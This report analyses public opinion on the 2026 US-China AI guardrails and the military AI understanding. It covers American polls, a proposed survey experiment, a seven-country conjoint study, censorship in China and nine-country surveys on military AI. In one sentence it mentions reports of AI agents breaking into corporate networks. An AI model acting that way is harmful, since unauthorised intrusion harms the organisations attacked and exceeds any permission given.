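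Two other critics cared less about China. Mary Lovely of the Peterson Institute for International Economics saw "very little of substance" and bad optics for Western democracies. Isaac Stone Fish, who runs a firm that studies business risks in China, thought Trump was right to go but knew of no group of Americans clamouring for him to meet Xi and Putin. That is probably true of the meeting, but large majorities say they want the government to take AI safety seriously. Trump could have presented the guardrails as an answer to that demand, but he spent much of the trip talking about his friendships with the other two leaders.

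Hardly anyone outside the government seems to have called the guardrails too restrictive. Companies had no terms to read, so they could not tell what they would lose. The administration itself argued against strict limits. Trump told reporters that whoever wins the AI race "wins", and Bessent said that American laboratories must stay ahead because they are the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If the guardrails ever restrict AI development, opponents will be able to quote both men.

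Americans may be more receptive to the military understanding because Bessent presented it. KJZZ describes him as more hawkish on China than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has favoured selling chips to China, and voters tend to trust conciliation more when it comes from a hawk. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent also argued that the rule had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. That argument directly addresses the fear of falling behind, but no poll has tested whether it persuades people.

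The White House called the trip a success, and Fox News called the summit a historic moment in global diplomacy. Most of the praise, like most of the criticism, was about the whole trip. We can learn from both which arguments politicians and commentators are likely to use about a fuller agreement with China, but not how many Americans would accept those arguments.

### What the polls measured

The table sets out the main polls by date. Two of them concern Trump's presidency as a whole, which matters for interpreting the others.

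| Dates in 2026 | Poll | Question | Result | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–26 May | Economist/YouGov | Trump's performance as president | 34% approve, 59% disapprove | After the Beijing summit |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC, adults | Trump's handling of AI | 67% disapprove | Around the Washington summit, before the accord |
| 30 September–5 October | Reuters/Ipsos, registered voters | Whether leaders take AI risks seriously | 57% say the administration does not do so enough or at all, 54% say so of Congress | Just after the accord |
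| Early November | Reuters/Ipsos, registered voters | Trump's handling of AI | 26% approve, 56% disapprove | Before Shenzhen |
| About a week after 3 November | Strength In Numbers/Verasight, adults | Trump's performance as president | 31% approve, 66% disapprove | Before Shenzhen |
| 20–23 November | Economist/YouGov, 1,623 citizens | Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin | Divided | From the day of the guardrails announcement |

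Disapproval of Trump's handling of AI fell from 67 per cent in the AP-NORC poll, reported by the Los Angeles Times, to 56 per cent in the November Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The fall is probably not real, so it is poor evidence that the accord improved opinion of him. In the November poll, 26 per cent approved and 18 per cent neither approved nor disapproved, so 68 per cent of those who took a side disapproved. If nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll took a side, the two results are almost the same. One poll also covered all adults, while the other covered only registered voters.

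Trump's rating on AI may mainly reflect what people think of him in general. In the Strength In Numbers/Verasight poll, disapproval of his presidency as a whole was also 68 per cent among those who gave an opinion (66 of 97 per cent). People who dislike a president tend to mark him down on every subject, particularly one they know little about. Some respondents had specific complaints. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who spoke to the Associated Press about its poll, was frustrated that Trump opposed regulation and would let companies do whatever they wanted. But the polls don't show how many of those who disapproved had a similar reason and how many just disapproved of Trump.

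Stewart wanted more restraint, but someone who thought Trump had already restrained AI too much would also have told the pollsters they disapproved. Other polls suggest that few people hold that view, so most of the specific complaints were probably like hers. Restraint is therefore unlikely to have caused the low ratings, although this doesn't show what people thought of any particular agreement.

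No poll published by early December appears to have asked Americans about the joint guardrails or the military understanding. The Economist/YouGov poll of 20 to 23 November came closest, because it began on the day Trump announced the guardrails. YouGov reports that Americans were divided about his meeting with Xi and Putin, but that question also involved Russia and the war in Ukraine. Someone who wanted guardrails on AI could still have disapproved of the meeting because Trump called Putin a friend.

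### Too many things changed at once

Comparing opinion before and after the agreements does not isolate their effect, because a good deal else of importance also changed in the autumn of 2026.

Republicans lost both chambers of Congress on 3 November, after the September understandings but before the guardrails. The Straits Times attributes the defeat largely to anger over the cost of petrol and goods. Voters were hardly punishing Republicans for restraining AI, since candidates from both parties campaigned for a pause in building data centres. Losing an election can also damage a leader's standing by itself, because allies keep their distance and the press describes a president in decline.

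Trump's popularity was already falling before he went to Shenzhen. In the Strength In Numbers/Verasight poll, his net approval (the share who approve minus the share who disapprove) was −35, down more than 6 points since October. The poll also found that 42 per cent of Americans considered prices the country's most important problem. After the trip, his approval among registered voters reached a new low in the Economist/YouGov series, and a quarter of his 2024 voters did not approve of his performance. YouGov's *Trump's net approval hits a new low* (2026) describes this as the continuation of a long-term trend, so the decline should not be blamed on the summit, let alone the guardrails.

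Technology was also in the news for other reasons. Since the summer there had been reports of AI agents breaking into corporate networks, and in the days around the summit, outages disrupted air travel, telecommunications and banking in the United States. YouGov (2026) found that about two-thirds of Americans thought major outages had become more common. The outages could have made guardrails more popular by reminding people what can go wrong with computer systems. They could also have lowered Trump's rating on AI, particularly after he spoke from China and told Americans to relax. A single approval figure would combine the two effects.

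The Nvidia scandal may have made Americans who followed it more suspicious of an AI agreement with Beijing, whatever its terms. Jensen Huang resigned as the company's chief executive after admitting to an affair with a woman who, according to press reports, may be a Chinese spy. In an Economist/YouGov poll from mid-November, 54 per cent of Americans thought the affair had compromised national security, while 17 per cent thought it had not. The question was about the affair, though, and people who believe that secrets leaked may still want the two governments to agree on how their armies use AI.

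Comparing polls from before and after the guardrails could badly misrepresent their effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that the guardrails raised approval of Trump's handling of AI by 4 points, while outages lowered it by 6 and the scandal by 3. Approval would fall by 5 points, and commentators could easily blame the guardrails. If each effect were reversed, an unpopular agreement could look like a success.

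General worry about AI has been fairly steady. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62 per cent of voters thought AI could get out of control and threaten the future of humankind, about the same share as in August 2025. A year of serious incidents hardly changed that answer, so an announcement without details probably wouldn't change it. Questions about the risk of AI are therefore a poor way to detect the public's response to an agreement.

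### The question that would settle it

A survey experiment could separate the guardrails from everything else, because the outages and the scandal would affect all the randomly chosen groups alike. One group would rate Trump's handling of AI without reading anything. Another would give the same rating after reading this text:

In November, President Trump said that he and Chinese President Xi Jinping had agreed to set joint guardrails on artificial intelligence. The two governments have not yet said what the guardrails will be.

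The gap between the two groups would measure how much news of the agreement changes approval of Trump on AI. Some people in the first group will already have heard the news, which would shrink the gap. Researchers should therefore also ask everyone at the end of the survey what they knew beforehand.

Pollsters should also ask the people who read the text whether they support the guardrails. They could ask a third group the same question about a version in which Trump announces guardrails for the United States alone. If support were lower for the joint version, that would show that involving China reduces support. If it were higher, that would suggest that people prefer restraint when China shares it. A fourth group could read the joint version without either president's name, to show how much of the response is to the two men.

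The same design would work for the military understanding, with one group reading that a human must approve every strike and another that a human must approve only the start of a major operation. Researchers could also test how the fear of losing the lead affects opinion by telling some people that the limits might let China catch up. Goddard reports that Trump's voters are particularly keen to stay ahead of other countries, so their responses would show whether his own supporters would accept the limits.

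Such a survey needs about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of 5 points when about half of people support the guardrails. The whole Economist/YouGov sample was roughly that size. Split into two groups, a sample like that could reliably detect only gaps of about 7 points or more.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Relations have become more strained since Shenzhen. In early December, Sky News Arabia reported that Washington had warned American companies about new Chinese regulations and that Beijing had accused Washington of double standards. The two countries' tariff truce expires on 10 January. If the leaders publish terms for the guardrails in Miami, pollsters will be able to ask Americans about the actual text. A survey taken before the summit would record what Americans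 thought when there was only a promise.

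## How reception differs between countries

The guardrails that Trump and Xi announced will need acceptance in both China and the United States, and a wider agreement would need it in other countries too. The best comparison of public opinion across these countries comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg. Besides the poll questions described earlier, it reports a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. A polling company surveyed at least 2,000 people online in each country in December 2025.

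### A choice between kinds of AI rules

Each respondent saw nine pairs of invented proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each topic, they read a short text about its benefits and risks. Each proposal was meant to either make people safer from AI harms or strengthen innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

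In the seven countries combined, people chose safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. They also preferred government rules to company rules and international rules to national ones, but each by only about 3 points.

In about 43 per cent of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. The published figures imply that when the purposes differed, respondents chose safety about 61 per cent of the time. By the same calculation, they chose international rules over national ones about 53 per cent of the time.

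Even proposals with a less popular feature had an average rating above 4, the midpoint of the scale. People who prefer national rules therefore do not necessarily oppose international ones.

The preference for safety was about equally strong in all three topics. The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, at 5 points, compared with about 2 points for the workplace and policing. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest this is because military AI most obviously affects people across borders. The result is encouraging for an agreement on military AI, but the preference for international rules is not very firm. It was almost 3 points stronger for the topic people saw last than for the one they saw first, a difference about as large as the average preference.

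Respondents also had little reason to think about the drawbacks of international rules, because the proposals did not mention a foreign partner, inspectors or any loss of national control.

### Results country by country

The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose a proposal with the first feature than one with the second. A negative figure means they preferred the second.

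| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 ± 2.4 | 5.2 ± 3.0 | 3.4 ± 2.9 |
| Germany | 21.0 ± 1.4 | 5.7 ± 1.5 | 4.2 ± 1.3 |
| United States | 16.8 ± 1.5 | 2.8 ± 1.5 | 0.4 ± 1.3 |
| South Africa | 14.2 ± 3.4 | −3.0 ± 3.5 | 7.0 ± 3.1 |
| Brazil | 9.3 ± 1.8 | −2.6 ± 1.8 | 4.6 ± 1.6 |
| India | 3.0 ± 3.2 | 1.6 ± 3.1 | 5.4 ± 2.8 |
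| China | 1.3 ± 1.4 | 10.5 ± 1.5 | −4.0 ± 1.3 |

People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules to national ones. When one proposal was national and the other international, Chinese respondents favoured the national one by about 54 to 46, while Americans split almost evenly.

China and India also had the weakest preference for safety. In both countries the preference is small enough to be due to chance, though it becomes clear without the weights that correct for differences between the sample and the population. Those weights matter most in India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, where the online panels included few people with little education. Some respondents there counted more than 16 times as much as the average respondent, which makes the results less precise.

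The Chinese preference for national rules is too weak to make an international agreement unpopular by itself. Adding up the published effects suggests that an international proposal that puts safety first and leaves the rules to governments would win about 54 per cent of choices in China, 60 per cent in the United States and 65 per cent in Germany and the United Kingdom. A national version would do slightly better in China, at 58 per cent. Leaving the rules to technology firms would reduce Chinese support for an agreement much more than making it international would.

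*Governing Artificial Intelligence* concludes that the American approach, which emphasizes innovation, company self-regulation and national rules, is the furthest from what people, including Americans, want. The criticism is fair on safety and, to a lesser extent, on self-regulation. But Americans were indifferent between national and international rules, so a president could choose either without going against public opinion.

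The preference for safety also varied with social position. It was 8.5 points weaker among people with a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these, although the two groups did not clearly differ on international rules. Most negotiators and legislators belong to the first group, so they may underestimate how much the public cares about safety.

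### Does the AI race explain the two exceptions?

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are less willing to accept international rules because of their countries' competitive position. Other researchers have found similar patterns in opinion on trade and the environment. The explanation is plausible, since a leading country has more to lose from shared limits.

The order of the countries fits this explanation fairly well, with China and the United States at the bottom. But the differences among the other five are mostly within the margin of error, and even the gap between Britain and the United States would appear by chance about one time in sixteen. India also had a stronger preference for international rules than Brazil, even though the researchers count only India among the top ten AI countries.

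The United States and China also differ by 4.4 points, more than the 3.8 points between the United States and Germany. If rivalry were the main cause, it should matter most for weapons. Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules for warfare, but Americans had no clear preference even there. Pew found that few Americans think their country has a lead to protect, although some may fear falling further behind.

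General attitudes to international cooperation could also explain the pattern. Respondents who wanted their country to work with others, even at the expense of some sovereignty, preferred international AI rules, while those with more nationalist attitudes had almost no preference. A country with many nationalists would therefore look reluctant whatever its position in AI.

The United States doesn't fit this explanation well, however. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, mainly about military AI. Americans' average agreement that international rules and cooperation help to secure peace was 5.4 out of 7, at least as high as in Taiwan and the six European countries surveyed. Agreeing with that statement is easier than giving up sovereignty, but Americans' answers don't suggest a general dislike of international rules.

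The best explanation for China may be its political system. Chinese respondents had by far the strongest preference for government rules, and in the seven countries combined, people who trusted their government more also preferred such rules more. People who expect their own government to control AI well have less need for an international body. This can't explain the United States, where the preference for government rules was weak, so the two exceptions may have different causes. National power alone could also explain both, since people in a powerful country may expect its rules to work without help from other countries. The experiment included only two such countries, so we can't separate the effect of power from that of the AI race.

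Chinese and American respondents' reluctance seems to be about whether rules should be international at all. When Gallego and colleagues offered only international proposals, respondents in both countries, like those in the other countries surveyed, preferred proposals that had many participants and were drafted by the UN.

### What people in China can hear and say

Opposition to AI is far less visible in China than in the United States. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) cites a 47-country KPMG survey in which 69 per cent of Chinese respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. Wang, a human rights researcher and advocate, argues against taking Chinese acceptance at face value because the state limits what people can learn and say about AI.

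Chinese censors have removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools or asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", as well as warnings that AI would lower the quality of creative work. When the law professor Lao Dongyan warned that surveillance and a proposed national online identity system would expand state control, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. State media also attacked her, so other critics can see what they risk.

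People in China who are unhappy about AI also have few organisations to join. Wang describes how the government has crushed independent campaign groups, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists since Xi came to power in 2012. American parents can sue a chatbot company and American unions can campaign against automation, but Chinese users mostly complain individually online. An agreement could therefore be unpopular in China without leading to organised opposition, and because there are no competitive elections, the government could not lose votes over it.

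Chinese technology companies have reason to keep quiet too. The authorities barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while investigating its sale to Meta, and eventually blocked the deal. A company that disliked an AI agreement would probably lobby officials in private rather than criticize it in public.

The Chinese government allows some criticism. People discuss scams and job losses, especially when they present their concerns as questions of responsible government. A court recently ruled that a company could not legally dismiss an employee on the grounds that AI had taken his job, and the case was widely discussed. Users also complained openly when companies withdrew AI companions in July. An agreement that the government presented as protection for workers or families would fit easily into this permitted debate.

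Wang's examples show why few people protest, but not how many would if they were free to. Many Chinese people may support AI because they find it useful, and the government may also silence those who don't support it. Chinese surveys could help separate these two explanations if people answer honestly.

### How far to trust Chinese survey answers

One warning sign is that Chinese answers are unusually alike, as they might be if people were afraid to stand out. When Lundgren and Tallberg asked people in seven countries whether AI requires regulation, China had the highest average, at 5.6 out of 7. It also had the smallest standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average, at 1.0 compared with 1.4 to 2.0 elsewhere.

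But people in Taiwan, who can freely criticise their government, gave similar answers in the military AI survey by Jungherr and colleagues. Average support for military AI was 5.4 in China and 5.3 in Taiwan, with standard deviations of 0.9 and 1.0, the two smallest of the nine. Some of the agreement in China may therefore come from a shared way of using rating scales. The comparison is imperfect because people in Taiwan have their own reason to support military AI, which is the threat from China.

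Frightened respondents could also have avoided the questions by choosing "cannot assess", but in China 827 of 1,000 people rated all six military uses, close to the 857 in Taiwan and more than in any of the other seven countries. Chinese respondents do not seem to have been careless either. In the seven-country experiment, 69 per cent of them passed a difficult attention check, compared with 57 per cent of Americans.

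The conjoint experiment has two further advantages: people who rate everything highly still have to choose one proposal, and a respondent's choice doesn't reveal which feature decided it. However, caution may have inflated the clearest Chinese result, the preference for government over companies, because it is also the answer officials would most like to see. Both surveys used online panels, so they provide little evidence about people who rarely use the internet.

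There is no strong sign that Chinese respondents lied about these subjects, although they might be less frank about Xi or the Communist Party. A harder problem is that people can honestly report opinions they formed without hearing opposing views. This matters more for Wang's warning that American negotiators should not treat Beijing's priorities as the full range of Chinese concerns than for predicting how respondents would receive an agreement, since they would hear about it through the same censored media.

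### Whether Beijing can concede more easily

A government that controls the news can present a concession as a victory or barely mention it, and no opposition party will call the deal a surrender. The trade-war experiments also suggest that Chinese leaders have some room to compromise, since most Chinese respondents approved of their country's conduct in every version of the story.

National pride could reduce that room. According to Wang, the government set a goal in 2017 to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in 2025 Xi called for using national resources to speed up the use of AI across the economy. People who have heard for years that AI is a national mission may wonder why their leaders have agreed to slow down. Censors can delete posts that ask this, but they would find it harder to hide foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres or an American president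 who boasts of outwitting Xi.

The balance probably depends on what an agreement restrains. A promise that humans will take part in military decisions takes nothing visible from the public and doesn't conflict with the 2030 goal. A limit on training compute would be harder to explain, especially if American companies appeared to give up less. This is inferred from how the Chinese system works, since none of these studies tested how people in China react to a concession on AI.

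Control over public debate can also weaken a government's bargaining position. In Putnam's account, negotiators gain leverage when they can truthfully say people at home would reject further concessions. American officials can point to senators and polls. If Chinese officials say their public would be angry, the Americans may reply that the government stirred up the anger and can calm it again. The Americans would believe the claim only if the anger had become hard to control, which would be dangerous for Beijing.

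American voters may also worry more about cheating. If an American company broke an agreement, a former employee or a journalist might expose it. Wang reports that China has no independent network of investigative journalists, lawyers and campaign groups that can openly challenge both the state and big technology companies. Verification in China would therefore depend more on inspectors. Some Americans might consider it inadequate to inspect both countries equally, but people in China would probably resent stricter inspections of their country.

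The American and Chinese governments may also mean different things by "AI safety". Chinese law requires providers of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and Wang argues that Beijing regards ideological control and regime security as central to AI safety. Vaguely worded joint guardrails could meet opposition in the United States if critics called them an endorsement of censorship.

The clearest Chinese reactions to the 2026 talks are official ones, such as the foreign ministry's vague statement after Shenzhen and Beijing's later complaint about double standards. These statements show how the government wants the talks to look, which may differ from how people in China see them. Praise or silence on Chinese social media would also be hard to interpret, because it could reflect the government's wishes rather than public opinion.

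### Military AI in nine countries

The survey by Jungherr and colleagues is useful for judging how an agreement on military AI might be received, although it did not ask about one. The polling company Ipsos interviewed 1,000 people in each of the nine countries between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely):

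- analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes
- recommending safe evacuation routes
- controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications
- identifying possible targets for air strikes
- suggesting attack options during combat
- running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention

The last use was the least popular in every country. The table compares it with the use of satellite images in eight of the nine countries, and shows how much people trusted three major powers to behave responsibly in the world. All figures are averages on a scale from 1 to 7.

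| Country | AI for satellite images | Lethal system without human intervention | Trust in US | Trust in China | Trust in Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.1 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Germany | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Finland | 5.0 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| United States | 5.2 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| France | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Italy | 5.2 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
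| Spain | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Taiwan | 5.4 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

People in these eight countries also strongly agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The average was above 6 in the United States and all six European countries, and 5.7 in Taiwan. Yet the lethal autonomous system scored below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain. Many people must hold both views, perhaps because the question described a defence system aimed at enemy units. The principle that Trump and Xi endorsed would therefore be easy to defend in all these countries, but the public might tolerate broad exceptions for defensive weapons.

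Holding other attitudes constant, people who saw greater risks from AI were slightly more supportive of its military uses. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some may think their own country needs a dangerous technology if its rivals will have it. Others may regard AI as powerful, both in the good and the harm it can do. The survey can't separate these explanations, but if the first is right, warnings about AI would do little to build support for a military agreement that left out a feared rival.

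Belief that AI benefits society best predicted support for military AI, followed by a hawkish attitude to military force. Opposition in principle to lethal autonomous weapons lowered support for the fully autonomous use but hardly affected support for the six uses taken together. A campaign against "killer robots" may therefore win support for a ban on those weapons without turning people against other military AI.

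Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support for military AI was between countries, and the rest was among people within the same country. People's attitudes to AI, military force and similar matters accounted for almost half of the variation between countries. An argument that persuades a hawkish voter in Finland may well persuade one in Spain.

### A two-power deal seen from outside

An agreement between the United States and China would affect people in countries that had no say in it. Their opinion also matters to the two powers, because companies could evade a limit by moving their work to a country that rejected it.

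People in the six European countries have little trust in either the United States or China. On average, Germans trusted the two almost equally little, and people in Spain trusted China more than the United States. These questions were about responsible behaviour in the world, not AI, but an earlier survey of 25 countries found that people trusted the EU more than either country to regulate AI. Europeans may therefore suspect that a deal between the United States and China serves the two governments that made it.

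People in other countries would also have reasons to welcome an agreement between the two powers to limit their most advanced systems. When Jungherr and colleagues asked whether unchecked AI development could threaten humanity's existence, average agreement ranged from 4.9 in Italy to 5.7 in France. People elsewhere would be safer under such an agreement without having to restrain their own companies, which might even catch up.

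A limit on deployment would be less welcome. Many of the AI products that Europeans use come from abroad, so a deal between the two powers could take an assistant away from people whose parliament never voted on the deal. Some of the users who protested against the loss of GPT-4o objected to having had no say, and people would have more reason to object if two foreign governments made the decision.

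Many Europeans may care more about whether Russia joins an agreement than about its terms. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who trusted Russia less were more supportive of military AI. An agreement between only the United States and China would not bind Russia. If European governments came under pressure to follow the same rules, opponents could argue that doing so would weaken Europe against the country it fears most.

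Taiwan is a special case because the deal would include both the United States, its main protector, and China, which threatens it. People there trusted the United States much more than China and gave autonomous defence systems the highest rating in the table. Any limit on such systems that China had helped to write would probably alarm them.

Beliefs about which country leads in AI could also affect how people react to an agreement. In most of the 15 countries in the poll described earlier, a majority said China was ahead of the United States. People who believe this may see a limit that applies equally to both countries as preserving China's lead, while Americans who believe their own country leads may see the same limit as a concession to China.

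As Finke observed, there is little data on public support for specific limits outside the United States, so these reactions are mostly inferred from answers to other questions. The British polls of 2023 suggest that people may want international rules yet expect little from any particular deal.

The two powers could reduce resentment by opening an agreement to other countries. But if the agreement took effect only after all of them had ratified it, it might come too late to restrain the systems that worry people.

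### The evidence for each country

The last column of the table rates the strength of the evidence on how people would react to an agreement between states. This evidence is weaker everywhere than the evidence on how people view AI regulation in general.

| Country | Main findings | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Wants safety before innovation, but has no clear preference between national and international rules | Moderate: many polls and several experiments, but hardly any on an actual agreement |
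| China | Strongly prefers government to company rules and mildly prefers national to international ones | Weak to moderate: careful surveys, but of people who live under censorship |
| United Kingdom | Strongest preference for safety, mild preference for international rules, least support for lethal autonomous systems | Moderate on principles, weak on an agreement |
| Germany | Strong preference for safety, clear preference for international rules, equally low trust in the US and China | Moderate on principles, weak on an agreement |
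| India | Prefers international rules, with at most a small preference for safety | Weak: imprecise estimates and a highly educated online sample |
| Brazil | Prefers safety and international rules, and slightly prefers company to government rules | Weak to moderate: one experiment with fairly precise estimates |
| South Africa | Prefers safety and international rules | Weak: one experiment with imprecise estimates |
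| Japan | Prefers broad participation and UN-led drafts, like the other countries in the Gallego experiment | Weak: one experiment, from 2024 |
| Finland, France, Italy and Spain | Strong support for human control over life-and-death decisions, low trust in the US and China | Weak: one survey, on military AI only |
| Taiwan | High support for military AI, much more trust in the US than in China | Weak: one survey, on military AI only |
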